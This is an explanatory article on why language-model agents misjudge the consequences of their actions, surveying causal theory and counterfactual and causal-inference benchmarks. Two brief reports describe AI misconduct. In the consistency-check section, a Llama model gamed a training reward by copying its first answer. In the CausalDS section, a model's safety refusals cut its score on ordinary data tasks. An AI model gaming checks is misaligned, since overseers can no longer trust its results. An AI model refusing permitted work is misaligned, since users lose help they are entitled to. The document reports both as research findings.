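# How language-model agents misjudge the consequences of their own actions

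## What is an agent asking when it considers what would happen if it took an action?

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, has it carried out, and reads the result. The model only produces text. Other software turns part of that text into a command, web request, file edit or message, executes it, and adds the result to the text the model reads next. People use these agents to fix software, search the web and handle tasks in online accounts.

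Each time an agent chooses an action, it relies on a prediction, written out or not, of what would happen if it ran this command, deleted this file or sent this message. Models get these predictions wrong by mistaking correlation for causation, mispredicting what an action will change, and mispredicting their own behaviour. Telling these errors apart requires being clear about the question, because "what would happen if" has more than one meaning and the right answer depends on which is meant.

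### The agent's loop

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) describes an agent as a language model in a feedback loop with an external environment. In each cycle the agent proposes candidate actions, evaluates them, selects one and executes it. It may then receive an observation. Many agents use ReAct, a 2022 pattern in which the model writes some reasoning before every action. In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), the model's context at each step contains its instructions, the task, and all its earlier thoughts, actions and observations. The model uses this context to generate a thought and then an action, and the environment returns an observation. The loop ends when the agent reaches an answer or runs out of steps.

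The environment has a state that the agent mostly cannot see. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the environment's behaviour as a probability rule, P(next state, next observation | current state, action). The agent receives only the observation. In the paper's example, deleting report.txt may print nothing, but trying to read the file many turns later should return an error. An agent that predicts only a command's output can be right about the output and still miss the important change in the state. A world model is anything that predicts the next state or observation from the current state and an action, so a language model acts as one whenever it predicts the result of a command.

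### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Judea Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels.

Association is how likely Y is when we observe X, written P(Y | X). For example, a shop can work out from its receipts that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Intervention is how likely Y is when someone sets X from outside, written P(Y | do(X)). In Pearl's example, a shop wonders what would happen if it doubled a price. It can't reliably predict this from old sales figures, because earlier price rises may have happened under different market conditions. A counterfactual, in the strict sense, is about what would have happened in a case already observed if something had been different. For example, given that Joe has two years of college and a certain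 salary, we might ask what he would earn if he had finished. This is written P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y if X had been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′.

When an agent chooses its next command, it needs to know what would happen if it ran that command, which is a question about an intervention. When it reviews a failed step and asks whether another command would have worked, it is asking about a counterfactual. If it only recalls what tends to follow such a command in the text it has read, it has an association, which may or may not match the answer to either question.

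Pearl's central claim about the levels is that information from a lower level cannot by itself answer questions at a higher one. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this claim. It shows that for almost all causal models, in a technical sense of "almost all", data from one level do not determine the answers at higher levels. Pearl concluded in 2018 that machine-learning systems fitted to passive data were confined to association. Acting is one way past this limit, and he notes that AI planners gain interventional knowledge by trying out the actions available to them.

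A structural causal model makes the three levels exact. As Bareinboim and colleagues define it, it has four parts:

- background variables U, which factors outside the model determine;
- the variables of interest V;
- for each variable in V, a function that computes its value from other variables in V and from the background;
- a probability distribution over U.

All the randomness is in the background variables U. Given their values, the functions determine every other variable. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the function that normally sets X with the constant x and leaves the other functions and the distribution over U unchanged.

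This replacement can greatly change a probability. Suppose an observer learns only the sum X and the difference Y of two dice. If the sum is 2, both dice show a one, so the difference must be 0 and P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1. If someone instead reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, the intervention is do(X = 2). It doesn't affect the dice, so the difference is 0 with its ordinary probability of 1/6. Records of past actions can mislead an agent in the same way when another factor, called a confounder, influenced both the actions and their apparent results.

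### A failed build

Suppose an agent has to build a program, which means turning source code into something a computer can execute. The build fails if the disk is full, which has probability 0.2. If there is room, the result depends on a flag, an optional setting on the build command. With the flag off, the build succeeds only if it can download a package from a server that responds half the time. With the flag on, it uses a copy already on the machine and always succeeds. The disk and the server are the background variables, the flag is the action, and whether the build succeeds is a function of all three.

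| Disk | Server | Probability | Flag off | Flag on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full | answers | 0.1 | fails | fails |
| full | silent | 0.1 | fails | fails |
| free | answers | 0.4 | succeeds | succeeds |
| free | silent | 0.4 | fails | succeeds |

Before any run, the agent is asking how likely success would be under an intervention on the flag. Switching the flag on gives success whenever the disk is free, so P(success | do(flag on)) = 0.8. If the agent leaves the flag off, the probability of success is 0.4.

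Now suppose the agent runs the build with the flag off, and the build fails. Would it have succeeded with the flag on? Pearl's procedure for answering such questions has three steps, which *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox et al., 2023) summarizes.

1. Abduction: infer the hidden facts of the case from what happened. The failure rules out the row with a free disk and a server that answers. The other rows have a total probability of 0.6, so the disk is full with probability 0.2/0.6 = 1/3, and free with a silent server with probability 2/3.
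2. Action: set the flag to on and leave everything else alone.
3. Prediction: compute the result. The build fails where the disk is full and succeeds where it is free, so it would have succeeded with probability 2/3.

*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out that the other levels use the same procedure with one step skipped. The procedure answers questions about interventions if abduction is skipped, and about association if the action step is skipped.

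The probability drops from 0.8 to 2/3 only because the failure makes it less likely that the disk was free. If the first run had succeeded, the disk would certainly have been free, and the flag would have worked with probability 1. The first run fails 60% of the time and succeeds 40% of the time, so the average is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) proves in general that counterfactual probabilities, averaged over everything that one might have observed, equal the interventional probability. An agent that still quotes 0.8 after the failure is using the average over both outcomes instead of the probability given the failure.

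By convention, this procedure holds the background conditions fixed and changes only the rule that set the flag. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) develops an alternative that keeps the rules and traces the difference back to other background conditions. On that reading, if the flag had been on, something earlier would have been different too, perhaps including the disk.

### Why planning ahead needs abduction too

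An agent needs abduction for planning as well as for hindsight. After the build fails, for example, the agent wants to know whether a retry with the flag on will work. If the state of the disk persists, the same disk that may have stopped the first run could stop the second, so the forecast is 2/3. The forecast returns to 0.8 only on a fresh machine whose disk has no connection to the old one. The agent therefore needs P(success | do(action), observations so far). This matches the expression that *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives for causal decision theory, one of several rival accounts of how to choose.

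The retry and the counterfactual happen to have the same answer with the flag on, but different answers with it off. In the counterfactual, the server still does not respond, because it either did not respond or did not matter in the run that failed, so the build is certain to fail again. In a real retry, the server may respond this time, so the build succeeds with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. A forecast has to keep the hidden facts that persist and resample those that do not, and an agent can misclassify them. For example, an agent that treats a full disk as a temporary fault will keep retrying a command that cannot work.

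Buesing and colleagues illustrate the same idea with a human example. Alice chose one of two job offers and has since learned a lot about both companies. She can use her experience to infer what conditions there are really like, ask how the other job would have turned out under those conditions, and use the answer the next time she faces a similar choice. She is then reasoning from what she inferred about these two companies instead of from a vaguer belief about companies in general.

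An agent can find out what a retry does by retrying, but it can't go back and run the failed build with the flag on. Even a large number of controlled trials may not settle what would have happened. If the agent knows only that builds on fresh machines succeed 80% of the time with the flag on and 40% with it off, the model above fits those rates, but so does one in which 60% of machines can build only with the flag on, 20% only with it off, and 20% either way. In this second model, every machine that failed with the flag off would have succeeded with it on, so the probability that the failed build would have succeeded is 1 instead of 2/3. Choosing between the models requires knowledge of the mechanism. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) applies the three steps to each step of a longer sequence of decisions, and notes that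 this requires full knowledge of both the probabilities and the mechanism behind them, which is rarely available.

### The loose use of "counterfactual"

Work on language models often uses "counterfactual" for any question with a changed premise. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking whether 6 would be divisible by 2 if 6 were a prime number. That question is not based on an observed case, and there is no hidden fact to infer.

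Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Executable Counterfactuals* that many tests of counterfactual reasoning reduce to interventions. One such test has models do sums in base 9 instead of base 10, which only requires them to change the base and calculate as usual. One of the paper's own problems also requires abduction, or inferring an unstated fact from the outcome. Ravi orders six catering trays at $68 each, with 14% off the price of the food and an undisclosed service fee per tray, and the total is $353.88. What would eleven trays have cost? The solver has to infer from the total that the fee is 50 cents per tray, then use it to calculate the new total of $648.78. If the problem states the fee, the solver no longer has to infer it, and the question becomes one about an intervention, though its wording hardly changes.

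So a high score on a "counterfactual" test may reflect skill at interventions alone. "Hypothetical" is the better word for the whole family.

### What an outcome depends on

An agent can know which kind of question it faces and still overlook something that affects the answer. The outcome of an action can depend on how the environment responds, what other actors do, and what the agent itself does later.

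The build so far has involved only the environment. The agent's intentions do not affect how the disk and the server respond to a command. The response is hard to predict because it depends on their hidden state and on how the command changes it.

Other people, firms and programs may notice an action and adjust to it. Hammond and colleagues give an example in which a worker, equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, applies to a firm that can see only whether the worker went to university. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and university costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy one 2, or 1.5 on average. If someone forces the worker to attend without the firm knowing, the firm applies its existing rule. The worker's expected payoff is then 3.5 if the rule is to hire graduates and −1.5 if it is to reject them. Suppose instead that the firm knows a lottery sends half of all workers to university. A degree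 now carries no information about temperament, so the firm's best response is to offer everyone a job, and the worker's expected payoff is 4.25. To predict the effect of an intervention in this example, one has to know whether the firm will learn of it before deciding whom to hire. An agent faces the same problem when it changes a price or edits a file that colleagues are also working on.

The agent's own later actions are easier to overlook. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agent's objective as its expected return over the sequences of events that its policy and the environment produce together. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. In the structural causal model of Buesing and colleagues, the policy is one of the functions, and intervening on a single action leaves the policy in place for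 every later action.

In the build example, the first run with the flag on succeeds with probability 0.8. If it fails, the disk must be full. An agent that infers this, clears the disk and runs the build again is certain to succeed by the second attempt, while an agent that keeps repeating the same command still has only a 0.8 probability of ever succeeding. Both agents take the same first action, but their chances of eventual success differ because they respond differently to a failure. An agent that chooses by lookahead, predicting the outcome of each candidate action and taking the one it rates best, therefore has to predict how it will respond to a failure, as well as whether the disk is full.

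## Can language models answer hypothetical questions correctly?

Language models answer many hypothetical questions correctly, but they are much less reliable when they have to infer an unstated fact, work from a premise that contradicts what they learned in training, or trace a change through a long chain of consequences. The first benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, mostly did not test these harder cases.

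### Early benchmarks

CRASS (2022) turned short "what if" statements into questions and compared models' answers with human-checked answers. IfQA (2023) asked factual questions based on a false assumption and scored each answer by how closely it matched a reference answer. CLadder (2023) described causal relationships in words and asked formal questions at all three levels of Pearl's causal hierarchy. CounterBench (2025) focused on formal counterfactual questions, with causal structures of graded difficulty.

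Lin and colleagues note that models did little better than chance on CounterBench when it came out, but newer models do better. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models, which scored between 90% and 93% on IfQA and between 77% and 86% on CounterBench.

These scores are hard to interpret as a measure of counterfactual reasoning. Vashishtha and colleagues point out that CounterBench gives models all the information they need, so they can skip abduction and work forwards from the changed premise. CLadder's questions often require specialized methods of causal inference, so a model may understand the situation but still fail because it misapplied a method.

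### Inferring a hidden fact

To isolate abduction, Vashishtha and colleagues wrote pairs of questions that differ only in whether the question states the hidden fact. Many of the questions are about short computer programs. One program takes a number x, draws a hidden whole number r between 2 and 8, and computes a result:

```
if x > 15:
    if r < 5:
        result = x + r
    else:
        result = r * x
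else:
    result = r - x
```

Suppose the program returned 23 when x was 20. What would it have returned if x had been 10 and r had stayed the same? The value of r isn't given, so a model first has to work it out from the original result. Since 20 is more than 15, the result was either 20 + r or 20 × r, and only the sum can equal 23, so r is 3. With x = 10, the program would have returned 3 − 10 = −7. In the interventional version of the question, r is given as 3, so the model only has to do the last calculation.

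The paper tested models on short programs like this one, longer programs with more nested conditions, programs with loops, and programs with three hidden numbers. Some questions have several possible answers because more than one hidden value fits what happened. The table gives the percentage of counterfactual questions for which each model listed exactly the right answers.

| Model | Short | Longer | Loops | Three hidden numbers |
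|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76.2 | 90.2 | 74.4 | 42.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 69.1 | 77.9 | 63.1 | 47.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 54.9 | 73.0 | 58.5 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.6 | 59.0 | 46.9 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4o | 25.6 | 32.9 | 4.4 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.3 | 32.8 | 9.0 | 37.0 |

Reasoning models such as o4-mini and QwQ-32B, which write out long reasoning before they answer, were nearly perfect when the question stated the hidden numbers. According to the paper's summary, the same models got less than half of the counterfactual questions right, but o4-mini scored that low only on programs with three hidden numbers. Most non-reasoning models scored below 10% on counterfactual questions about loops, though they could exceed 70% when given the hidden number.

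Some of the gap comes from how much searching the questions require. In one question with three hidden numbers, a program returned 3,640 when x was 16, and the model must work out what it would have returned for 18. The answer is 3,920 if the first hidden number is 10, and 3,848 if it is 19. Both values fit the evidence, so a model that stops at the first one has an incomplete answer. But even with partial credit for incomplete lists, o4-mini scored only 51.9 out of 100 on this set.

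The paper's word problems avoid this complication. Each has a single hidden amount that the solver can work out from the total, like the service fee on Ravi's catering trays. GPT-4o solved 93.1% of the problems when they stated this amount and 68.6% when the model had to infer it. Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 95.1% to 82.2%, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from 75.3% to 60.7%. An extra step of arithmetic would lower accuracy somewhat anyway, but GPT-4o's drop of 24.5 points is large for one step, given that it made few errors on the rest of the calculation.

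The models' written workings show what went wrong. Some models tried every possible value of the hidden number in turn. Some assumed a value, such as r = 3, because the problem was too complex for them. Others split the problem into more and more cases without reaching an answer. When o4-mini graded the workings, larger Qwen2.5 models calculated more accurately than smaller ones but were no better at following the right plan. The grader gave the lowest marks for planning to solutions that began by trying every value, which was harsh because this is a good way to do abduction when there are only seven possible values.

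Training can improve models' answers to hypothetical questions. Vashishtha and colleagues trained some small Qwen2.5 models on short programs by having them imitate a stronger model's written reasoning. They trained others by reinforcement learning, in which the models tried problems themselves and were rewarded for correct answers. Imitation raised the 7B model (with 7 billion adjustable parameters) from 13.9% to 59.0% on short programs, but lowered its score on code with loops from 3.3% to 2.1%. Reinforcement learning raised the two scores to 67.8% and 8.1%, and also improved performance on the word problems, which the model had not trained on. On loops, the trained model usually had the right plan but made calculation mistakes.

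All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have come out since. The results are good evidence that abduction is a separate source of error, but they do not show how often the best models of late 2026 get abduction wrong.

### Which stage fails

Models can also fail when there is nothing to infer. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) splits counterfactual reasoning into four stages. In one example, a student from a low-income family has no tutoring, studies five hours a week and scores 78 in an exam. The question is what the student would have scored with tutoring.

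1. Identify the relevant variables: tutoring, family income, hours of study and exam score.
2. Work out which variables affect which. Here, tutoring affects the score both directly and through hours of study.
3. Identify what the question changes, which is whether the student has tutoring.
4. Predict the consequences. In the example, study time rises to nine hours and the score to 85.

The paper tested GPT-5, o4-mini-high, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-235B, DeepSeek-VL and two Llama 4 models on 11 sets of questions involving text, images, mathematics and code. At each stage, the models received the correct results of the earlier stages, so an early mistake could not lower a later score.

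The models were good at the second and third stages. They mostly scored above 90 out of 100 for working out which variables affect which, and they usually identified the change correctly. They were weaker at the first stage, especially when they had to find an intermediate variable the text did not mention, such as hours of study.

The models also did poorly at the last stage, predicting the final outcome, even when they were given the correct variables, relationships and change. GPT-5 scored from 69.4 on a set about writing code to 88.0 on CRASS, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 47.3 to 75.2, and Llama 4 Scout from 39.2 to 63.5. Yang and colleagues tested four of the models on four of the sets with step-by-step prompting and tools for picking out the variables, which together raised scores by 5 to 14 points.

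Missing abduction can't explain most of these failures, because the question sets include tasks that don't require it, such as sums in other number bases. The models go wrong in working out the consequences of the change, a step that reasoning models did almost perfectly on Vashishtha and colleagues' programs.

Differences in scoring may account for some of this contrast. A program has a definite output, while the answer to an everyday question can be a matter of judgement. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a marathon runner collapses, and the model has to name the intermediate cause. The expected answer is dehydration, but one prompting method led models to answer "overexertion" or "lack of training", which Yang and colleagues treat as overthinking. Overexertion is a reasonable explanation, though, so a low score can partly reflect disagreement with the person who wrote the expected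 answer.

### Premises that contradict what a model knows

A model may also understand a premise but still fall back on facts it learned in training. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on two Qwen2.5 models they had trained on competition mathematics with reinforcement learning. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite some test problems so that each explicitly replaced a familiar rule with a false one.

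In one problem, a car travels 120 km in 2 hours, and the text defines average speed as time divided by distance. The answer under this definition is 1/60, but the model answered 60. Another problem changed the rule for counting the divisors of a number. The usual method is to add one to each exponent in the number's prime factorization and multiply the results, but the new rule was to add the results instead. Since 12 = 2² × 3¹, the new rule gives 3 + 2 = 5. The model found the right exponents, then multiplied as usual and answered 6.

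The 7B model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on the altered ones, and the 3B model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. Abduction played no part in these drops, because the problems stated all the information the models needed. Faulty questions explain little of the drop, since three PhD students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 95% of them solvable.

Chen and colleagues present the result as a weakness of reinforcement learning, but they did not test the models on the altered problems before training. The models may have been just as likely to ignore the new rules then. Both models are also very small by current standards, and larger ones may be better at following an unfamiliar rule.

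Newer and larger models make a similar mistake with stories. In *CoBe*, Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues wrote 2,377 short scenarios and asked models to rewrite each one as if a particular event had been different. A correct rewrite changes only that event and its consequences. The most capable models available scored 53.94% on average.

In one scenario, a surgeon sees a fractured femur on a scan and schedules an operation. The models had to rewrite the story with the surgeon recommending physiotherapy instead. The fracture should still be there, and the staff should be baffled by the decision. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that the bone was intact and that the staff processed the referral as normal. In another scenario, a professor has noticed that the sky stays clear whenever he listens to classical music on the way to the observatory. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a comet. Asked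 what would have happened if he had played the music, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the sky stayed clear.

Both models were asked to trace the effects of one change, but they wrote a plausible story with details that fit together. Raghavan and colleagues describe this as answering a question about association instead of a counterfactual one. They illustrate the difference with two statements about President Kennedy's assassination. If Lee Harvey Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, someone else did, because Kennedy is known to have died. But if Oswald had not shot him, Kennedy would have survived, assuming Oswald acted alone.

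Claude's rewrite could be defended on the grounds that surgeons rarely recommend physiotherapy alone for a broken femur, so if this one had, perhaps there was no fracture. CoBe's scoring excludes this backtracking interpretation, and the benchmark uses "would have" to signal that the earlier facts stay fixed. Some of the models' errors may therefore come from misreading the question. CoBe's interpretation is still the useful one for an agent deciding what to do, because prescribing physiotherapy doesn't change whether the bone was already broken.

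### Open-ended questions

Many hypothetical questions have no single correct answer. One good answer to "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?" might discuss the slower spread of mobile internet access, and another might discuss how people would arrange to meet. To test models on such questions, Wang and colleagues built WhatIfBench, a set of 220 questions from sources such as the *xkcd* "What If?" site and alternate-history forums. Of these, 113 are about science and technology, 79 are about history and society, and 28 combine the two.

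GPT-5.4 gives each answer a process score and a rubric score. For the process score, it breaks the answer into claims, lists the causal links between them, and checks whether the answer clearly supports each link. The score is the percentage of links that pass. For the rubric score, it marks the answer from 1 to 10 on several criteria written for that question, such as whether the answer explains the main mechanisms and acknowledges uncertainty. The final score is the average of the two, with the rubric marks converted to a percentage.

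| Model | IfQA | CounterBench | WhatIfBench process | WhatIfBench rubric | WhatIfBench final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.6 | 83.6 | 65.9 | 63.3 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.9 | 80.0 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0 | 78.3 | 60.4 | 52.2 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.4 | 85.7 | 55.8 | 54.5 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 93.0 | 76.7 | 58.1 | 46.5 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 52.0 |

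GPT-5.5 had the best final score, 64.62%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since the test.

The process score measures whether an answer supports its causal links, not whether those links are true. If an answer explains that a longer day would weaken gravity and that weaker gravity would make trees grow taller, both links could pass, though the first is false. The score can also be too low, because the model that extracts the links makes mistakes. When people checked samples of the extracted links, they judged between 8% and 11% invalid.

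Under the rubric, answers lose marks for factual errors, but also for leaving out things the model had no reason to include. One question asks what would have happened if American women had flown combat missions in the Second World War. The answer discussed pilot shortages, public controversy and women's rights after the war, and received 5 out of 10. Its lowest mark, a 3, was for failing to explain what earlier change could have led the military to accept women as combat pilots. The question did not ask for this, and the model could not see the criteria. GPT-5.4 was also instructed to give the lower mark when in doubt. Without scores for answers by human experts, it is unclear how far 64.62% is below the score of a good human answer.

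The judge is a language model from the same company as the top-scoring model, so it might favour that model. To check, Wang and colleagues repeated the scoring with Claude Sonnet 5. The ranking was identical, and final scores changed by only 0.63 points on average. The automatic final scores also correlated with human ones at 0.83, compared with 0.94 between human raters. This makes the ranking fairly credible, but both judges could still make the same mistakes, such as accepting a false claim about history.

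The paper sorts the problems in answers with a final score below 60 into several types:

- Premise drift: the answer departs from the premise, for example by assuming that people have smartphones after all. This affected 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and between 30% and 39% of the other models'.
- Causal gaps: the answer does not support a link or leaves out a step between cause and effect. This was the most common problem for every model, affecting between 49% and 70% of weak answers.
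- Fragmented structure: the answer does not connect its consequences into a continuous chain. This affected between 37% and 55%.
- Missing mechanisms: the answer gives too little detail about how a change would produce its effects. This affected between 19% and 57%.

An answer could also fail the question's own criteria, and many had more than one problem. The labels are based partly on the same scores used to identify the weak answers, so they help describe the low scores but are not independent evidence of their causes.

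### Does the premise get lost in a long answer?

Premise drift has at least two possible causes. A model might lose track of the premise as its answer gets longer, or it might recite familiar facts from the start, as Chen and colleagues' models did with the speed formula. These causes are hard to separate using WhatIfBench because its questions have unfamiliar premises and also call for long answers.

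One experiment suggests that answer length matters little, at least when answers are capped at 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words. GPT-5.5's final score was 65.58 when Wang and colleagues asked for shorter answers, 65.21 when they asked for longer ones, and 64.62 under the standard instructions. If the model steadily lost the premise as it wrote, the longer answers should have scored clearly worse. But the experiment covered only one model, the one with the least premise drift, and an agent's record of a task can be much longer than these answers. A better test would compare long answers about real history with equally long answers about invented worlds, where the model has no familiar facts to recite.

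The causes need different remedies. Repeating the premise may help a model that has lost track of it. But if an agent has not worked out that a full disk could have caused its build to fail, reminding it of the question will not provide that inference.

### Checking an answer by undoing the change

Lin and colleagues propose a check called double counterfactual consistency. The model answers a question, changes something in it and answers again, then undoes the change and answers a third time. The first and third answers should match. If they don't, the model repeats the process until they do. This took 3.97 attempts on average.

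In one example, a shop sells 40 televisions. A quarter are smart TVs, an eighth are analog, and the rest are OLED. Phi-4 correctly calculated that 25 were OLED. It then changed the problem so that a promotion had sold five more smart TVs while the total stayed the same, and got 20 OLED sets. When it removed the promotion, it got 25 again, so the answer passed.

In another example, Qwen3 8B worked out that a traveller who uses an ounce of sunscreen every hour would need four 8-ounce bottles. It changed the rate to an ounce every two hours, and the answer fell to two bottles. When it tried to reverse the change, it restored the hourly rate but also doubled the size of the bottles. The third answer was two instead of four, so the check rejected the attempt. The first answer had been right, so a failed check does not always mean the first answer was wrong.

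The researchers tested the method on six small models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. The method improved accuracy on two altered versions of a set of school mathematics problems, one with irrelevant details added and the other with an extra condition. However, the Qwen models did not improve on the problems with irrelevant details until the researchers removed the worked examples from the prompt, which had disrupted the models' usual way of reasoning. On altered programming questions, the method helped the Llama models and hurt the others. It made little or no difference on the original mathematics problems.

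Lin and colleagues also used the check as a reward in training, which worked slightly better on the altered mathematics problems but gave the models a way to cheat. After too much training, one Llama model wrote in its working for the third question that the answer should be a random number, then gave 55, the same as its first answer. The researchers recommend stopping training early, or hiding the first answer from the model when it writes the third.

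A more basic limitation is that the check never tests the middle answer, the one to the hypothetical question. It can catch a model that handles a change inconsistently, but a model that ignores the changed premise and answers from prior knowledge can give the same answer three times and pass. With the altered speed formula, it could answer 60 every time. The check also doesn't test abduction when the question states every fact the model needs.

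## Do models mistake what accompanies an action for what the action causes?

Many models mistake what accompanies an action for what it causes, especially when the question contains no warning about the difference. The best models of 2026 identify the causal structure of a described situation almost perfectly, but their most common reasoning mistake is to claim an effect that the data cannot establish. This matters for agents because they often learn what an action does from records of other people's actions, and those people's reasons for acting may be related to the outcome.

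### A misleading incident log

Suppose an agent looks after a website. When something breaks, the agent can roll back, or return the software to its previous version. It has a log of 200 past incidents.

| Incidents | Recovered with rollback | Recovered without rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 40 of 80 (50%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Mild | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| All | 59 of 100 (59%) | 78 of 100 (78%) |

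Recovery was more common with rollback among both severe and mild incidents, even though the bottom row makes rollback look harmful. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. It happens here because severity is a confounder. Engineers mostly rolled back severe incidents, which are less likely to recover whatever anyone does.

To remove its influence, the agent can work out the recovery rate at each level of severity, then average the rates using how common each level is overall:

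P(recovery | do(action)) = Σ P(recovery | action, severity) × P(severity)

The sum runs over the levels of severity. Half of all incidents are severe, so the recovery rate is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 72.5% with rollback and 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 60% without. The raw rates are weighted by P(severity | action) instead. Because 80% of the incidents that engineers rolled back were severe, the raw rate for rollback is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 59%. An agent that relies on the raw rates leaves the new version running, which lowers the recovery rate by 12.5 percentage points.

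The formula is valid only if severity is the only confounder. If experienced engineers roll back more often and also fix things faster, the agent has to adjust for experience too. But adjusting for more columns can make the estimate worse. If the log records the number of errors an hour after the rollback, adjusting for that number would hide part of the rollback's effect. The agent can't tell from the log alone which columns to adjust for, so it has to know something about how incidents work.

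### How well models draw causal conclusions

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, tested this kind of inference without any real-world content. Each problem in their benchmark, Corr2Cause, lists which of up to six variables correlate, and the model must decide whether a causal claim follows. For example, if A and B each correlate with C but not with each other, and there are no other variables, then both A and B must cause C. If A and B do correlate with each other, but become independent once C is known, then A may cause C, which causes B, or B may cause C, which causes A, or C may cause both. The claim that A causes C doesn't follow, because it is false in the last two cases.

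All 17 models in the original test, from small BERT-type classifiers to the GPT family, did little better than chance. Some learned the task from training examples but failed when the wording changed. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) later tested reasoning models, using the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's "valid" verdicts that are right with the share of valid claims it finds. Random guessing scores 20.4 and GPT-4 had scored 29.1, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.6 and o3-mini 66.3. Splitting the task into four prompts, one for each stage of a standard algorithm, raised o3-mini's score to 83.8. The single prompt given to the reasoning models also listed the algorithm's steps, so better reasoning explains only part of their lead over GPT-4.

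Real decisions usually involve data as well as a list of correlations. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CausalPitfalls, a benchmark built from 75 simulated datasets, each with more than 500 rows. It covers 15 kinds of problem, including Simpson's paradox. In one dataset, a drug appears to help patients overall but harms both the young and the old. Each problem comes in five versions with progressively fewer hints. The easiest version names the confounder and tells the model to adjust for it, while the hardest only asks whether the treatment affects the outcome. Models answered either directly from the data or after writing code to analyse it, and GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric. The table gives scores out of 100.

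| Model | Direct | With code | Easiest, with code | Hardest, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 40.7 | 43.0 | 56.7 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2 | 37.3 | 57.8 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 32.4 | 36.1 | 55.6 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.4 | 31.8 | 46.0 | 21.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.2 | 29.4 | 39.7 | 18.3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 17.0 | 20.6 | 33.1 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.8 | 19.9 | 32.2 | 7.6 |
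| Gemma 2 9B | 13.7 | 13.2 | 19.1 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9 | 12.9 | 26.0 | 7.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.4 | 7.7 | 9.4 | 2.7 |

Some of the low direct scores reflect the difficulty of doing statistics on hundreds of rows without code. On problems about confounding and misleading samples, using code raised o4-mini's score from 41.4 to 62.0. But code did not close the gap between the easiest and hardest versions, which suggests that models were better at making an adjustment than at identifying when one was needed. The easier versions also specified what to include in an answer, such as whether Simpson's paradox was present, so part of the gap may come from what models included in their answers.

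Du and colleagues also tested whether a drink's name could outweigh data on its effects. They gave three models one dataset in which the drink was beneficial and another in which it was harmful, and labeled the drink either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar" in each. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial in all four cases, regardless of its name. All three models were therefore right only half the time.

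These models are all old by now, but *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested twelve newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.3. Each task combined an invented story with a table of data, which the model could analyse by writing code. On questions with a right or wrong answer, GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1% in an exam modelled on real datasets and 90.4% in a harder one. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 68.6% and 85.4%, though safety refusals lowered its first score. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

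Every model could work out from a story which variables affect which. The most common reasoning error was to claim that the data could reveal an effect when they could not. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate. Irrigation also depends on how easily water passes through the soil, which directly affects erosion too. Nobody measured this confounder, so no adjustment can remove its influence.

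The subsidy alone doesn't solve the problem, even though it changes irrigation without otherwise affecting erosion. Economists call such a variable an instrument, and most of the false claims in the exams relied on one. Finding the average effect with an instrument requires further assumptions, such as that irrigation has the same effect on every field, which the causal structure alone doesn't justify. Some models answered nearly every answerable question correctly but declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. If the incident log left out severity, such a model might confidently report an effect of rollback when it should have said that the effect couldn't be determined from the log.

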